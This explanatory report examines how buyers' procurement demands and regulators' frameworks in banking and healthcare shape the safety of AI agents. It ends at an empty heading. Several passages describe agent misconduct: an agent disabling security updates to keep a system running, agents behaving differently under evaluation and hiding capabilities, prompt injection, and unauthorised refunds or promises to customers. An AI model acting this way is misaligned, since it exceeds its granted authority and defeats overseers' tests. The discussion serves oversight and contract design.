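# Enterprise procurement requirements and the safety of AI agents

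## What does a company ask for when it buys an AI agent?

A procurement requirement is a condition that a product or its seller must meet before an organisation will buy the product or keep paying for it. Companies have long required software sellers to encrypt stored data, for example, or to produce an auditor's report on their security. They now set requirements for AI agents too. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. Banks and hospitals tend to be demanding buyers because they hold sensitive records and answer to regulators. A seller that cannot meet their requirements may lose the sale, so these requirements could influence how safely agents behave, depending on what buyers ask for and how much of it they can check.

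### The agent and the companies behind it

There is no single agreed definition of an agent, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives a useful list of core parts in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A language model reads the request and decides what to do. Written instructions set its role and limits, memory stores relevant information from earlier exchanges, and tools let it act on other systems, such as by changing a database entry. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, added to the list controls, such as access limits and human approvals, and a system that logs what happens.

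IMDA also separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to carry them out. An agent that can issue refunds has a larger action-space than one that can only look up appointments, even if a clerk approves every refund and nobody supervises the lookups.

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The vendor sells the agent, and the buyer uses it. Sometimes the developer is also the vendor. The supply chain can also be longer. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), describes companies that hire systems integrators to design, build and operate agents for them.

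The vendor and the model's developer control different parts of an agent. The vendor can decide which tools the agent gets, where an approval step goes and what the log records. How readily the model oversteps its instructions depends heavily on how the developer trained it, and the buyer may have no contract with the developer. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), written by an American industry coalition for hospitals and other healthcare organisations, has buyers ask which outside models a product uses. Its sample terms, which name OpenAI and Anthropic among the possible suppliers, require the vendor to impose the same restrictions on any supplier that handles patient data, so the hospital's demands reach the developer only through the vendor, if at all.

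### One purchase, from first request to renewal

A hospital group might want an agent to handle patients' requests to move appointments, explain bills and send out copies of records. A bank buying an agent to answer customers' questions would go through much the same stages, with added pressure from bank supervisors, who expect it to check and monitor its suppliers.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council wants the hospital to first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The hospital then grades the proposed system by the harm a failure could cause (low, medium, high or critical), and the grade determines how much scrutiny the system gets later. Our example is hard to grade. A wrongly moved appointment often does little damage, which suggests a low grade. But the description of the medium grade already assumes that people review all outputs, and the hospital is buying the agent partly to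 avoid that review.

The buyer next issues a request for proposals, a document in which it describes what it wants and invites vendors to bid. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, urges buyers to state measurable conditions in this document, because conditions left out are unlikely to be added later. For example, a buyer could write "Staff must approve every refund above $100" rather than "The agent should be trustworthy."

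The bidders then answer a security questionnaire. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's template has 25 standard questions for AI vendors and 69 more that are specific to AI, though small and rural hospitals can keep to a baseline. There are also standard forms that companies use to assess themselves, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). At this stage, most of the hospital's information about a product comes from its vendor.

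Legal review is harder for an agent than for earlier AI products. The law firm Buddle Findlay explains in *Agentic AI* that most technology contracts are written for AI that produces an output and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent acts and the person may find out afterwards. Lawyers have therefore begun to borrow terms from outsourcing contracts. *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (Mayer Brown, 2026) lists warranties, service levels tied to outcomes and rights to audit the vendor among them. However, the Open Contracting Partnership, which advises public bodies on purchasing, cautions in *Contract clauses* that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail.

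In the pilot, the hospital tries the agent on a limited scale. ISACA advises buyers to use their own examples and try to make the system fail, checking whether approval steps trigger when they should and whether the logs are reliable. The hospital could have a tester ask for somebody else's records, or plant instructions in a document the agent will read to see whether they divert it from its task (an attack known as prompt injection). Unlike a questionnaire, a pilot gives the buyer direct evidence of the agent's behaviour, but only of the behaviour that somebody thought to test. If the hospital judges the pilot only by the number of phone calls saved, it will learn little about the agent's safety.

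The guides disagree on when to do this testing. ISACA puts it before the contract is signed, while the Health Sector Coordinating Council puts most of it after signing, during installation. A buyer that tests after signing has lost some of its leverage, unless the contract lets it cancel after a failed test.

The requirements that remain become obligations in the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clauses require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of planned changes to the model, let the customer test them first and report critical incidents within two hours. The customer may delay or reject an update that fails its tests. The clause on model changes deserves more attention for an agent than for ordinary software, because a new model from the developer can change how the agent behaves even when the vendor hasn't rewritten any code.

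At renewal, the security and compliance teams reassess the product and the hospital decides whether to keep paying for it. Renewal is the hospital's best chance to penalise bad conduct, if it has noticed any and is able to leave. The law firm Bristows recommends in *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* that the contract settle in advance whether a departing customer can take its workflow settings and decision logs in a usable form.

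### Five recurring demands

The same five demands recur throughout these stages: human approval, audit logs, access controls, data residency and security certificates. Different people in the hospital press for them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council proposes that security and compliance staff vet the vendor, lawyers and purchasing staff negotiate the contract, and the business unit (here, the department that deals with patients' requests) make the case for the agent and answer for its performance. Each group's fears follow fairly directly from its responsibilities.

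**Human approval** is a step at which a person must accept the agent's proposed action before it takes effect. The Australian government's guide for buyers, *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026), includes the question "Where do people review or approve AI outputs?" In *Key questions to ask*, the Open Contracting Partnership assigns the policy on human oversight to the business unit. The unit's manager wants to avoid irreversible mistakes, and compliance staff want a person who can answer for the decision. But the manager also bought the agent to save staff time, and every approval step reduces that saving. The term "human approval" is also imprecise. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, and three of the four include some form of approval. A vendor offering any of those three could truthfully tell the hospital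 that its agent has human approval.

**Audit logs** record what the agent did, when, with which permissions and on whose authority. The Health Sector Coordinating Council has buyers ask which activities the vendor logs, how long it keeps the records and whether customers can see them. Security and compliance staff want logs because they fear being unable to reconstruct an incident for a regulator or the patient concerned. An agent's records may be held in several places. The vendor's log might show that the agent opened a patient's file, while the developer holds the exchange with the model that led the agent to open it. Bristows therefore advises that the contract cover how detailed the logs are and what happens when they are spread across providers.

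**Access controls** determine what the agent can see, use or change. Security teams aim for least privilege, which means giving the agent only the data, tools and credentials its task needs. One standard question from the Health Sector Coordinating Council is "Are user permissions role-based and configurable?" This suits software that employees log into, but it doesn't cover what the agent itself can access. A separate sample clause comes closer by requiring the vendor to limit the system to the minimum patient data it needs for its purpose.

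*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four other countries, illustrates the security team's fear with a hypothetical company whose agent sorts customer support requests and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants it broad access at start-up without a proper review. An attacker takes over that component. Because the agent still relies on old permission checks, the attacker can use it to manage accounts, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

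**Data residency** is a commitment to store or process data only in stated places. *Questions to ask AI suppliers* includes the question "Where is data stored or processed, including offshore locations?" Storage and processing both matter because a vendor might store patients' records in the right country but send each request to a model running in another. Privacy officers and lawyers want to avoid breaking privacy law or a promise made to patients. They usually also ask whether anyone will train models on the data and when the vendor will delete it. Some buyers go further and ask for zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep prompts and outputs after processing them.

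**Security certificates** are outside assessments of how a company protects its systems. Three come up repeatedly: SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period; HITRUST, a certification scheme common in American healthcare; and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. For the most critical systems, the Health Sector Coordinating Council offers the clause "Vendor shall obtain annual SOC 2 Type II certification and provide reports to Customer." With certificates, the buyer's security team doesn't have to inspect each vendor from scratch, and it can show that it did its checks if something goes wrong. The certificates mostly cover the company's controls rather than how a particular agent behaves.

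### Alignment-relevant properties, priced and unpriced

An agent can still do something nobody wanted when all five demands are met. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much of the time as possible, which might disable security updates because they require a restart. No attacker is involved, and the agent may well have had permission to change the settings. The directorate warns in the same guidance that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that some AI systems have hidden their true capabilities or given false information.

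An alignment-relevant property is a feature of an agent's behaviour that bears on whether it does what its principals intend, even when nobody is watching. Principals are the people and organisations the agent acts for. One such property is scope adherence, the tendency to stay within the task and permissions given even where the agent could exceed them. Encryption is useful but is not an alignment-relevant property, because it gives a buyer no information about how the agent behaves. Access limits are a less obvious case. They restrict what the agent can do, whereas scope adherence concerns how it uses the access it still has.

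Buyers may value a property of an agent and still give vendors no reason to supply it. A property is priced if having it, rather than only claiming it, raises a vendor's expected revenue, and unpriced otherwise. Suppose two vendors promise that their agents stay within scope, but only one vendor's agents do. If both vendors can expect the same revenue, scope adherence is unpriced, even if every customer asked about it.

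Let *q* be the chance that a buyer discovers, through a pilot, an audit or an accident, that the vendor's claim is false, and let *V* be the revenue the vendor would then lose. Having the property is worth roughly *q* × *V* to the vendor, so on financial grounds alone the vendor will build it only if that exceeds the cost. With $1 million at stake and a 1% chance of discovery, the property is worth $10,000, which does not pay for much engineering. Raising the chance to 30% makes it worth $300,000, even if the buyer asks the same question. The property is also worth more if many customers demand it, because one improvement can often serve all of them.

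### Safety or paperwork

There are two opposing views of how buyers' demands affect AI agents. The first is that they push agents towards safety, because buyers can withhold money and set conditions that regulators have not yet imposed. A vendor that builds an approval step or finer permissions for one bank can also sell them to other banks. ISACA takes this view when it calls procurement "a strategic control point" for managing the risks of AI.

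On the second account, the demands push vendors towards paperwork. Answering a questionnaire takes less work than changing an agent, and the person reading the answers often cannot test them. Guides for buyers reflect this concern. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that organisations which rely solely on standard questionnaires and certificates may take on systems that later prove biased, insecure or unreliable. The Australian guide *Questions to ask AI suppliers* advises buyers to look for "Evidence of testing, not just assurances."

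If the first account is right, vendors and developers should have changed their products in response to buyers, and agents that behave better should win more business. If the second is right, vendors should produce more documents while their agents behave as before. The answer may differ from one demand to another. A vendor will struggle to fake an access limit in a competent pilot, because a tester can try to get past it. A promise that the agent behaves the same way unobserved is much easier to make and much harder to check, and buyers may not ask for it. None of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's 69 AI-specific questions is about whether a model acts differently when it detects a test.

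## What do banks demand, and who makes them demand it?

A bank that buys an AI agent answers to supervisors, the public agencies that check whether banks operate safely and obey the law. Their examiners can ask what the agent may do, who approved that, and how the bank would know if the agent did something else. Often only the vendor has the answers, so the bank needs a contract that requires the vendor to provide them. Supervisors influence the companies that sell agents mainly through these contracts.

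### The bank answers for its suppliers

Third-party risk management is how a firm checks and monitors its suppliers. The US banking agencies' 2023 guidance covers the whole relationship: planning, investigating the supplier before signing, negotiating the contract, monitoring performance and ending the arrangement. It suggests many topics for the contract, including audit rights, subcontractors and termination.

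A bank remains responsible for the tasks it outsources. If a vendor's agent quotes a customer the wrong overdraft fee, the bank has misinformed its customer, even though it neither wrote the software nor trained the model. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), applies this principle to products that run on another company's model. The bank may not know it depends on that company, but it still answers to regulators if the product leaks data or harms customers.

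The agencies now want to loosen the process. On 11 September 2026 they proposed guidance to replace the 2023 version, promising to "move away from overly broad, process-driven approaches". Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). A bank would therefore have more freedom in how it checks a vendor, but the same reason to care what the vendor's agent does. The proposal is not final, and on 13 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced a longer comment period.

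### Guidance that stopped short of agents

Banks run a separate set of checks on models, such as the formulas that estimate whether a borrower will repay. A bank can lose a lot of money by using a bad model, or by using a good one for the wrong purpose. On 17 April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this "model risk". The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

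The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound practice for banks that buy models. A bank should learn about a model's design, the data behind it and its performance, have somebody validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance acknowledges that the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods as proprietary.

In a footnote, however, the agencies leave generative and agentic AI out of scope because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their existing risk management when choosing controls for these models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

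As a result, banks had federal advice on validating a vendor's credit-scoring formula, but that advice didn't cover an agent that could discuss the loan with the borrower. Banks lost less than this might suggest, because the agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Some of the guidance would also fit agents badly. A validator can compare predicted defaults with actual defaults, but has no equally simple way to check a conversation in which an agent opened three records, answered a question and declined to give a refund.

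By contrast, the Canadian supervisor's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers AI along with other models, whether a bank builds or buys them (Torys, *OSFI Updates And Expands Scope Of Guideline E-23 For AI Governance*, 2025).

### What OCC examiners look for

On 4 November 2026 the OCC addressed the gap with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, so the framework is about the chatbots and agents that banks already use.

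The OCC describes sixteen components, or areas of control, and groups them into six pillars:

- Purpose is what the bank permits the agent to do.
- Risk is the harm that could follow if the agent's output or action is wrong.
- Control is whatever prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions. It includes human approval and monitoring, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity.
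- Oversight concerns who watches the agent and who is accountable for it. Its components include governance, performance monitoring and reporting.
- Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure and recover from it while essential services continue.
- Assurance is evidence that the controls keep working, from testing, documentation, vendor management and internal audit.

The central principle is that controls should be stronger when the possible consequences are worse. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This is a sensible correction for a bank that judges a product by its technology. But sophistication still matters when two agents have the same permissions, because the more capable agent may use them in ways nobody anticipated.

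Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that examiners may weigh when they grade a use of AI: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (roughly, where the system comes from). The grades run from Tier 1, the most serious, to Tier 4. The table condenses the profiles and examples in Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

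| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and with some autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
| 2: High | Acts directly, or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors | Agent-initiated messages to customers, AI-assisted underwriting |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision; a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
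| 4: Low | Takes no direct action; no exposure to customer or financial data | General staff questions, ordinary coding help |

An agent that answers customers' questions about their accounts probably belongs in Tier 2. If the bank also let it issue refunds without approval, it would start to resemble the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1. The bank can therefore move an agent to a lower-risk tier by removing a permission, without changing the model. The OCC offers the tiers only as illustrations and attaches no fixed set of controls to any of them.

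### Why an optional framework matters

The framework creates no enforceable standard. The OCC writes mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do, and it tells examiners that it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

Examiners also have limited means of punishing a bank that ignores it. Their usual tool is a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal criticism that the bank must address. Crowell & Moring explains that since 2 November 2026 an OCC examiner has needed either a violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk to issue an MRA. If a bank can't say what its agent is allowed to do, the examiner may raise the problem but have no grounds for an MRA.

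Banks still have good reasons to prepare. The laws on lending, payments and the treatment of customers apply whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may also refer to the framework in upcoming examinations, so a bank knows roughly which questions to expect. A compliance officer would therefore want the contract to give the bank a right to the vendor's records, so that they are ready when examiners ask for them.

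A bank can therefore add a contract term because a supervisor asks about the subject, even though no rule requires the term. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) tells vendors to expect their contracts to be compared with what banks need to show examiners. The law firm sells advice on such contracts and has a reason to see a need for them, but its prediction is plausible. The pressure is still weaker than a legal duty, because a vendor that dislikes a clause can truthfully reply that the OCC doesn't require it, and the bank then has to rely on its own bargaining power.

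### Turning the framework into clauses

Mayer Brown proposes several clauses, which it presents as its own views rather than OCC requirements. In its example, a customer-service agent may answer account inquiries and schedule appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability for claims.

The contract for this agent would contain a delegation of authority, a document companies have long used to state which employees may sign for what. This one would state what the vendor may and may not do with its agents on the bank's behalf, so it would list the two permissions and the three prohibitions. Without it, the bank and the vendor could later disagree about whether "customer service" included a small goodwill refund.

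The limits also have to be testable. "The agent handles routine inquiries" is hard to test because the parties can argue about what is routine. Mayer Brown wants the contract to specify the data, systems, tools and accounts the agent may use and the actions it may take. The bank might specify that the agent can read the balance and recent transactions of a customer who has logged in, and can write only to the appointments calendar. A tester can then ask for a refund in fifty ways, perhaps claiming that a branch manager has already agreed to it, and check whether any money moved.

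The bank can enforce the contract's prohibitions on issuing refunds and waiving fees by withholding the agent's access to the systems that do so. It can't enforce the prohibition on accepting liability in the same way, because an agent with no access to payments could still write, "This was our mistake and we will cover your loss." The agent could also tell a customer that it has waived a fee when it hasn't. The OCC identifies false statements about fees, interest rates and account status as potential sources of legal liability, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. To prevent either kind of statement, the bank depends on the model's behaviour, or on another system that checks messages before customers see them.

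Escalation thresholds define when the agent must stop and ask a person. The contract could require it to hand over any conversation in which a customer disputes a charge, reports fraud or asks for compensation. A precise trigger is better than an instruction to escalate "where appropriate", which leaves the agent with the discretion the bank is trying to limit. The agent must still use some judgement, since a customer may describe fraud without using the word, so the bank should test it on indirect complaints as well as obvious ones. These thresholds don't ensure that the employee who receives the case will catch the agent's mistakes.

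The vendor must also report actions outside the delegation of authority. Suppose the agent refunds a $35 fee that the bank charged in error. The customer is pleased, and an employee would have made the same decision, but under the OCC's framework the bank may still treat the refund as a control failure because the agent had no authority to issue it. This part of the framework is the closest to scope adherence, since it applies even when nobody loses money.

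Reporting only works if somebody notices the action. The bank can find an unauthorised refund in its own payment records, but it needs transcripts to find an unauthorised promise. The vendor may hold those transcripts, and it has little reason to search them for its own failures. Crowell & Moring suggests that banks consider whether they can compare logs of what a system did with what they permitted it to do. For the customer-service agent, that means a right to the transcripts as well as the vendor's reports.

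Finally, the vendor warrants, or promises, that the agent will stay within its guardrails. Vendors have reason to resist an absolute promise, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write in every conversation. For higher-risk uses, Mayer Brown suggests that the parties may agree on a materiality qualifier. The bank is then entitled to a remedy such as compensation only for a material breach, but the vendor still has to report lesser ones. One mistaken $35 refund would lead to a report and no payment, but four thousand of them would cost $140,000. The bank would want the contract to count such breaches together, because otherwise the vendor could argue that each one was immaterial.

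This compromise has mixed effects on the vendor's incentives. Reporting makes the bank more likely to discover that the agent oversteps, while the qualifier reduces what the vendor loses when it does. If the parties measure materiality by financial loss, the vendor loses nothing directly from a harmless overstep, even if it reveals a tendency that will cause harm later. If someone at the bank reads the reports, the bank can still hold them against the vendor at renewal.

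### When the agent changes after approval

The bank agrees to all this based on the agent it tested, but the vendor may later replace the model, rewrite the agent's instructions or connect new tools. Steptoe notes that validating such a system once may not be enough. New permissions can also make an agent riskier even if the model stays the same. Mayer Brown therefore recommends change control, a formal review before any expansion of the agent's access or autonomy takes effect.

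National Law Review lists advance notice of material model changes among the contract issues that the OCC raises, along with sufficient rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a vendor's system. Notice is much more useful when it comes with a right to revalidate the changed agent before customers use it, as in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clauses. Suppose a bank approved a customer-service agent after 500 test conversations. When a new model arrives, the bank repeats them and finds that the agent now promises compensation in six. The bank needs a test version to discover this, and it needs the old version to keep running while the vendor fixes the problem. If the old version is retired on schedule anyway, the bank has to accept the new agent or switch the service off.

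If the developer retires the old model, the vendor can't keep it running for the bank without a matching promise from the developer. A contract that requires notice of "material" changes also lets the vendor decide which changes are large enough to mention, and the vendor may not know how a developer's update affects this particular bank's customers. A safer contract would name the changes that require notice, such as a new model version, rewritten instructions or an additional tool.

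Financial firms seem to take more care over approving AI than over monitoring it. In the October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the reported figures were over 90% for approval before deployment and about half for monitoring afterwards. The firms described their own practices, and "monitoring" could range from reading transcripts daily to glancing at a quarterly summary. But if the gap is real, some firms will first learn from customers that an agent has changed since approval and is making mistakes.

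### Binding terms in Europe, guidelines in Singapore

The European Union gives its banks firmer contractual rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and Article 30 sets out what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain. Every contract must describe the service, name the regions or countries where the supplier provides it and processes data, oblige the supplier to help after an incident, and give the customer termination rights. If the service supports a "critical or important function", the contract must also include precise performance targets, rights to monitor and audit the supplier, and an exit plan with a transition period.

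A European bank buying an agent for such a function therefore doesn't have to persuade the vendor to grant audit rights, because the law requires them. But Article 30 is mainly about keeping services running and data secure, and a contract could satisfy it without specifying when the customer-service agent must escalate a complaint. A bank could use the performance targets to limit unauthorised promises per 10,000 conversations, but Article 30 doesn't require it to choose that target over the more familiar ones for uptime and response speed. DORA gives banks stronger rights to obtain answers from vendors, although the OCC has better questions about what an agent does.

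In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover AI agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, grade each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it, and apply controls throughout its life, including when it changes. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a failure to follow them when it assesses an institution's risk. Unlike the OCC, MAS would include the technology's complexity in the grade, so moving the customer-service agent to a more complex model could lead to stricter controls even if its permissions stayed the same.

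### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

A large enough buyer can also make its own public demands. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, chief information security officer of JPMorgan, the largest American bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. He wrote that incidents at suppliers over the previous three years had forced the bank to act quickly, including by cutting off some suppliers. He asked software companies to give security at least as much priority as new products, to make their default settings secure, and to provide continuous evidence that their controls work instead of relying on annual compliance checks.

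One of Opet's examples, an AI service that organises employees' calendars, is close to an AI agent. It connects directly to the company's email, so an attacker who takes over the service may gain access to confidential messages. Opet urged other customers to reject such connections until suppliers offer something better. If enough large customers did so, a vendor would have a financial reason to redesign the product for everyone. A small bank making the same demand alone could expect little more than the vendor's standard contract.

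The letter was a public appeal, though, with no deadline or penalty. A supplier could agree with all of it and still wait to see what JPMorgan put in the next contract. Its demands also focus much more on attackers and access than on the AI's judgement. A calendar assistant could meet all of them and still send details of a confidential merger to the wrong colleague.

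## What do hospitals and health insurers demand?

Hospitals and health insurers buy AI products that handle patient records, and a mistake by one of these products can change the care a patient receives. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A prior-authorisation agent assembles the records an insurer requires before it agrees to pay for a treatment, and the insurer may use its own agent to process the request.

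In the United States, buyers' demands start with a privacy law much older than these products. Demands about the AI itself are newer and mostly voluntary, and regulators in the United States and Britain relaxed some of them in 2026.

### Patient data under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects identifiable patient data held by most healthcare providers and health insurers. A company that handles this data for them is a "business associate" and must sign a business associate agreement before receiving any. In this agreement, a scribe vendor promises to use the recordings only for permitted purposes, protect them, report breaches, and, if feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends.

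HIPAA applies further down the supply chain than most purchasing terms do. If the vendor sends patients' conversations to another company's model, that company is generally a business associate too. It needs its own agreement with the vendor, and regulators can penalise it directly. A developer that wants hospitals' business, even through a vendor, therefore has to change the terms on which it handles data, but not how its model behaves.

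HIPAA's Security Rule adds technical requirements for electronic records. Access controls must admit only authorized people or software programs, so the rule already covers an agent that logs in by itself. Audit controls must record activity in systems that contain patient data and allow someone to examine it. The rule doesn't specify how detailed the record must be, so a log could show that the scribe opened a file and saved a note, but not what the doctor said.

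These controls address failures like one described in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). In September 2024, a former Ontario hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Ontario has its own health privacy law, but an American hospital would want its HIPAA controls to prevent the same thing.

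These requirements do much less to address errors in a note. Suppose a doctor prescribes metoprolol for high blood pressure and the AI scribe writes "metformin", a diabetes drug. The scribe had permission to open the file, it wrote in the right patient's record, and no data leaked. The Security Rule requires hospitals to protect the integrity of records, but it defines integrity as the absence of unauthorised changes, and the hospital had authorised the scribe to write notes. So the vendor may have met every HIPAA obligation even though the patient's record lists the wrong drug.

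HIPAA no longer covers patient data once the details that identify patients have been properly removed. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* therefore advises hospitals to sign contracts that restrict how vendors use such data, forbid them from re-identifying patients, and give hospitals the right to audit them.

### Voluntary guidance for American hospitals

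The Joint Commission, which inspects and accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit founded by clinicians, announced a partnership in June 2025. The Joint Commission (2025) said it would bring AI guidance to over 80% of American healthcare organisations. That figure is the share they hoped to reach and doesn't measure how many follow the guidance, which came out that September.

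The guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. Several go beyond HIPAA. A hospital should ask how the vendor tested the product for its intended use, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the product on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. The hospital can collect the answers about risks, biases and limitations with the Coalition's model card, a standard product summary that the vendor fills in.

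The advice on monitoring fits scribes less well. Under the guidance, hospitals should check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often, and tools that help with documentation only periodically. A scribe is a documentation tool, but the next doctor to see the patient may rely on its note when choosing a treatment. A hospital that takes the categories literally could check a scribe too rarely.

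The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can look across hospitals for faults that no single one sees often enough to recognise. The reports would do more to punish careless vendors if they named the product, because other buyers could then avoid it.

None of this is compulsory. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification based on the guidance, as 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* reports, but it certifies the healthcare organisation rather than the product. According to its text, the guidance is not meant to direct how companies develop AI tools. It can still affect what they build if hospitals make good answers a condition of purchase.

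### The disclosure rule that Washington withdrew

Federal rules briefly required some of these disclosures. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme for electronic health record systems. Its HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied with them, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), these attributes included the tool's intended use, the patients it was meant for, and its known risks, training data and external validation.

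The rule had a wide reach, since 99% of hospitals reported having a certified record system in 2024. But it applied only to predictive tools that came with such a system, so a hospital that bought a stand-alone scribe might have received no disclosures.

ONC proposed withdrawing the requirement in December 2025 and published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, developers no longer have to provide any source attributes or meet the accompanying duties to manage the risks of predictive tools. In its proposal, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. That may be a fair description of doctors' use of the disclosures, since few would read about training data between patients. The argument is weaker for purchasing, because one informed reader can help a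 hospital avoid a bad product.

ONC removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had proposed removing, and kept all the criteria on privacy and security. Federal certification still covers how a record system protects data, but it no longer requires the developer to explain the system's predictive AI.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed requirements will depend on contracts instead. Commenters had warned ONC that healthcare providers would have to check products themselves and negotiate for what certification used to guarantee. A large hospital group has lawyers and data scientists for this, but a rural hospital with a small IT department probably has to take whatever the vendor offers.

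### When a scribe becomes a medical device

England's National Health Service (NHS) has more specific demands for AI scribes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (second version, March 2026) tells hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer, list the hazards, and write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use. Staff must review and approve what the scribe produces before anyone acts on it. The hospital should also audit notes for accuracy, using data it collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer.

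NHS England also keeps a registry of suppliers and the evidence they submit, so each hospital doesn't have to request the same documents. But the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England only makes preliminary checks that their submissions are complete, and it endorses none of them.

The March guidance said that a scribe which summarises conversations would probably count as a medical device. On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, decided otherwise. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product that only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters for a clinician to review is not a device. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected that these products also interpret what people said and decide what matters.

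The change probably reduced patient protection less than it might seem. The registry had required only registration in Class I, the lowest class of device, and the law requires certification by an outside body only from Class IIa upwards. But Class I registration did require suppliers to keep monitoring their products after sale.

The MHRA treats agents differently. One of its examples is a scribe that saves its notes without review, decides which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them. That product is a medical device, and so is one that suggests diagnoses, even if a clinician reviews every suggestion. The MHRA leaves a product unregulated only if it is limited to paperwork, such as notes and letters, and gives a clinician the result to review. A vendor of such a product therefore has a financial reason to build a review step, but no similar reason to ensure the review is careful.

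The decision also depends on how the manufacturer describes the product. In another of the MHRA's examples, a summarising scribe counts as a device because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even though the MHRA leaves a scribe with identical software unregulated. A manufacturer can't avoid regulation with a disclaimer if its sales material makes medical claims, and the agency expects manufacturers to design products that stay within their stated purpose.

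Scribes may soon do more than take notes. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to hospitals on the same day, NHS England officials predicted that scribes would come to order medicines and tests, and told hospitals to buy products that connect to the patient record. They asked hospital boards to secure contract rights to audit suppliers and manage changes, including updates to the AI model. They also wanted hospitals to check whether a new function turns the product into a medical device. Without that check, a software update could turn a note-taking product into an agent without the hospital noticing.

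### How hospitals vet what they buy

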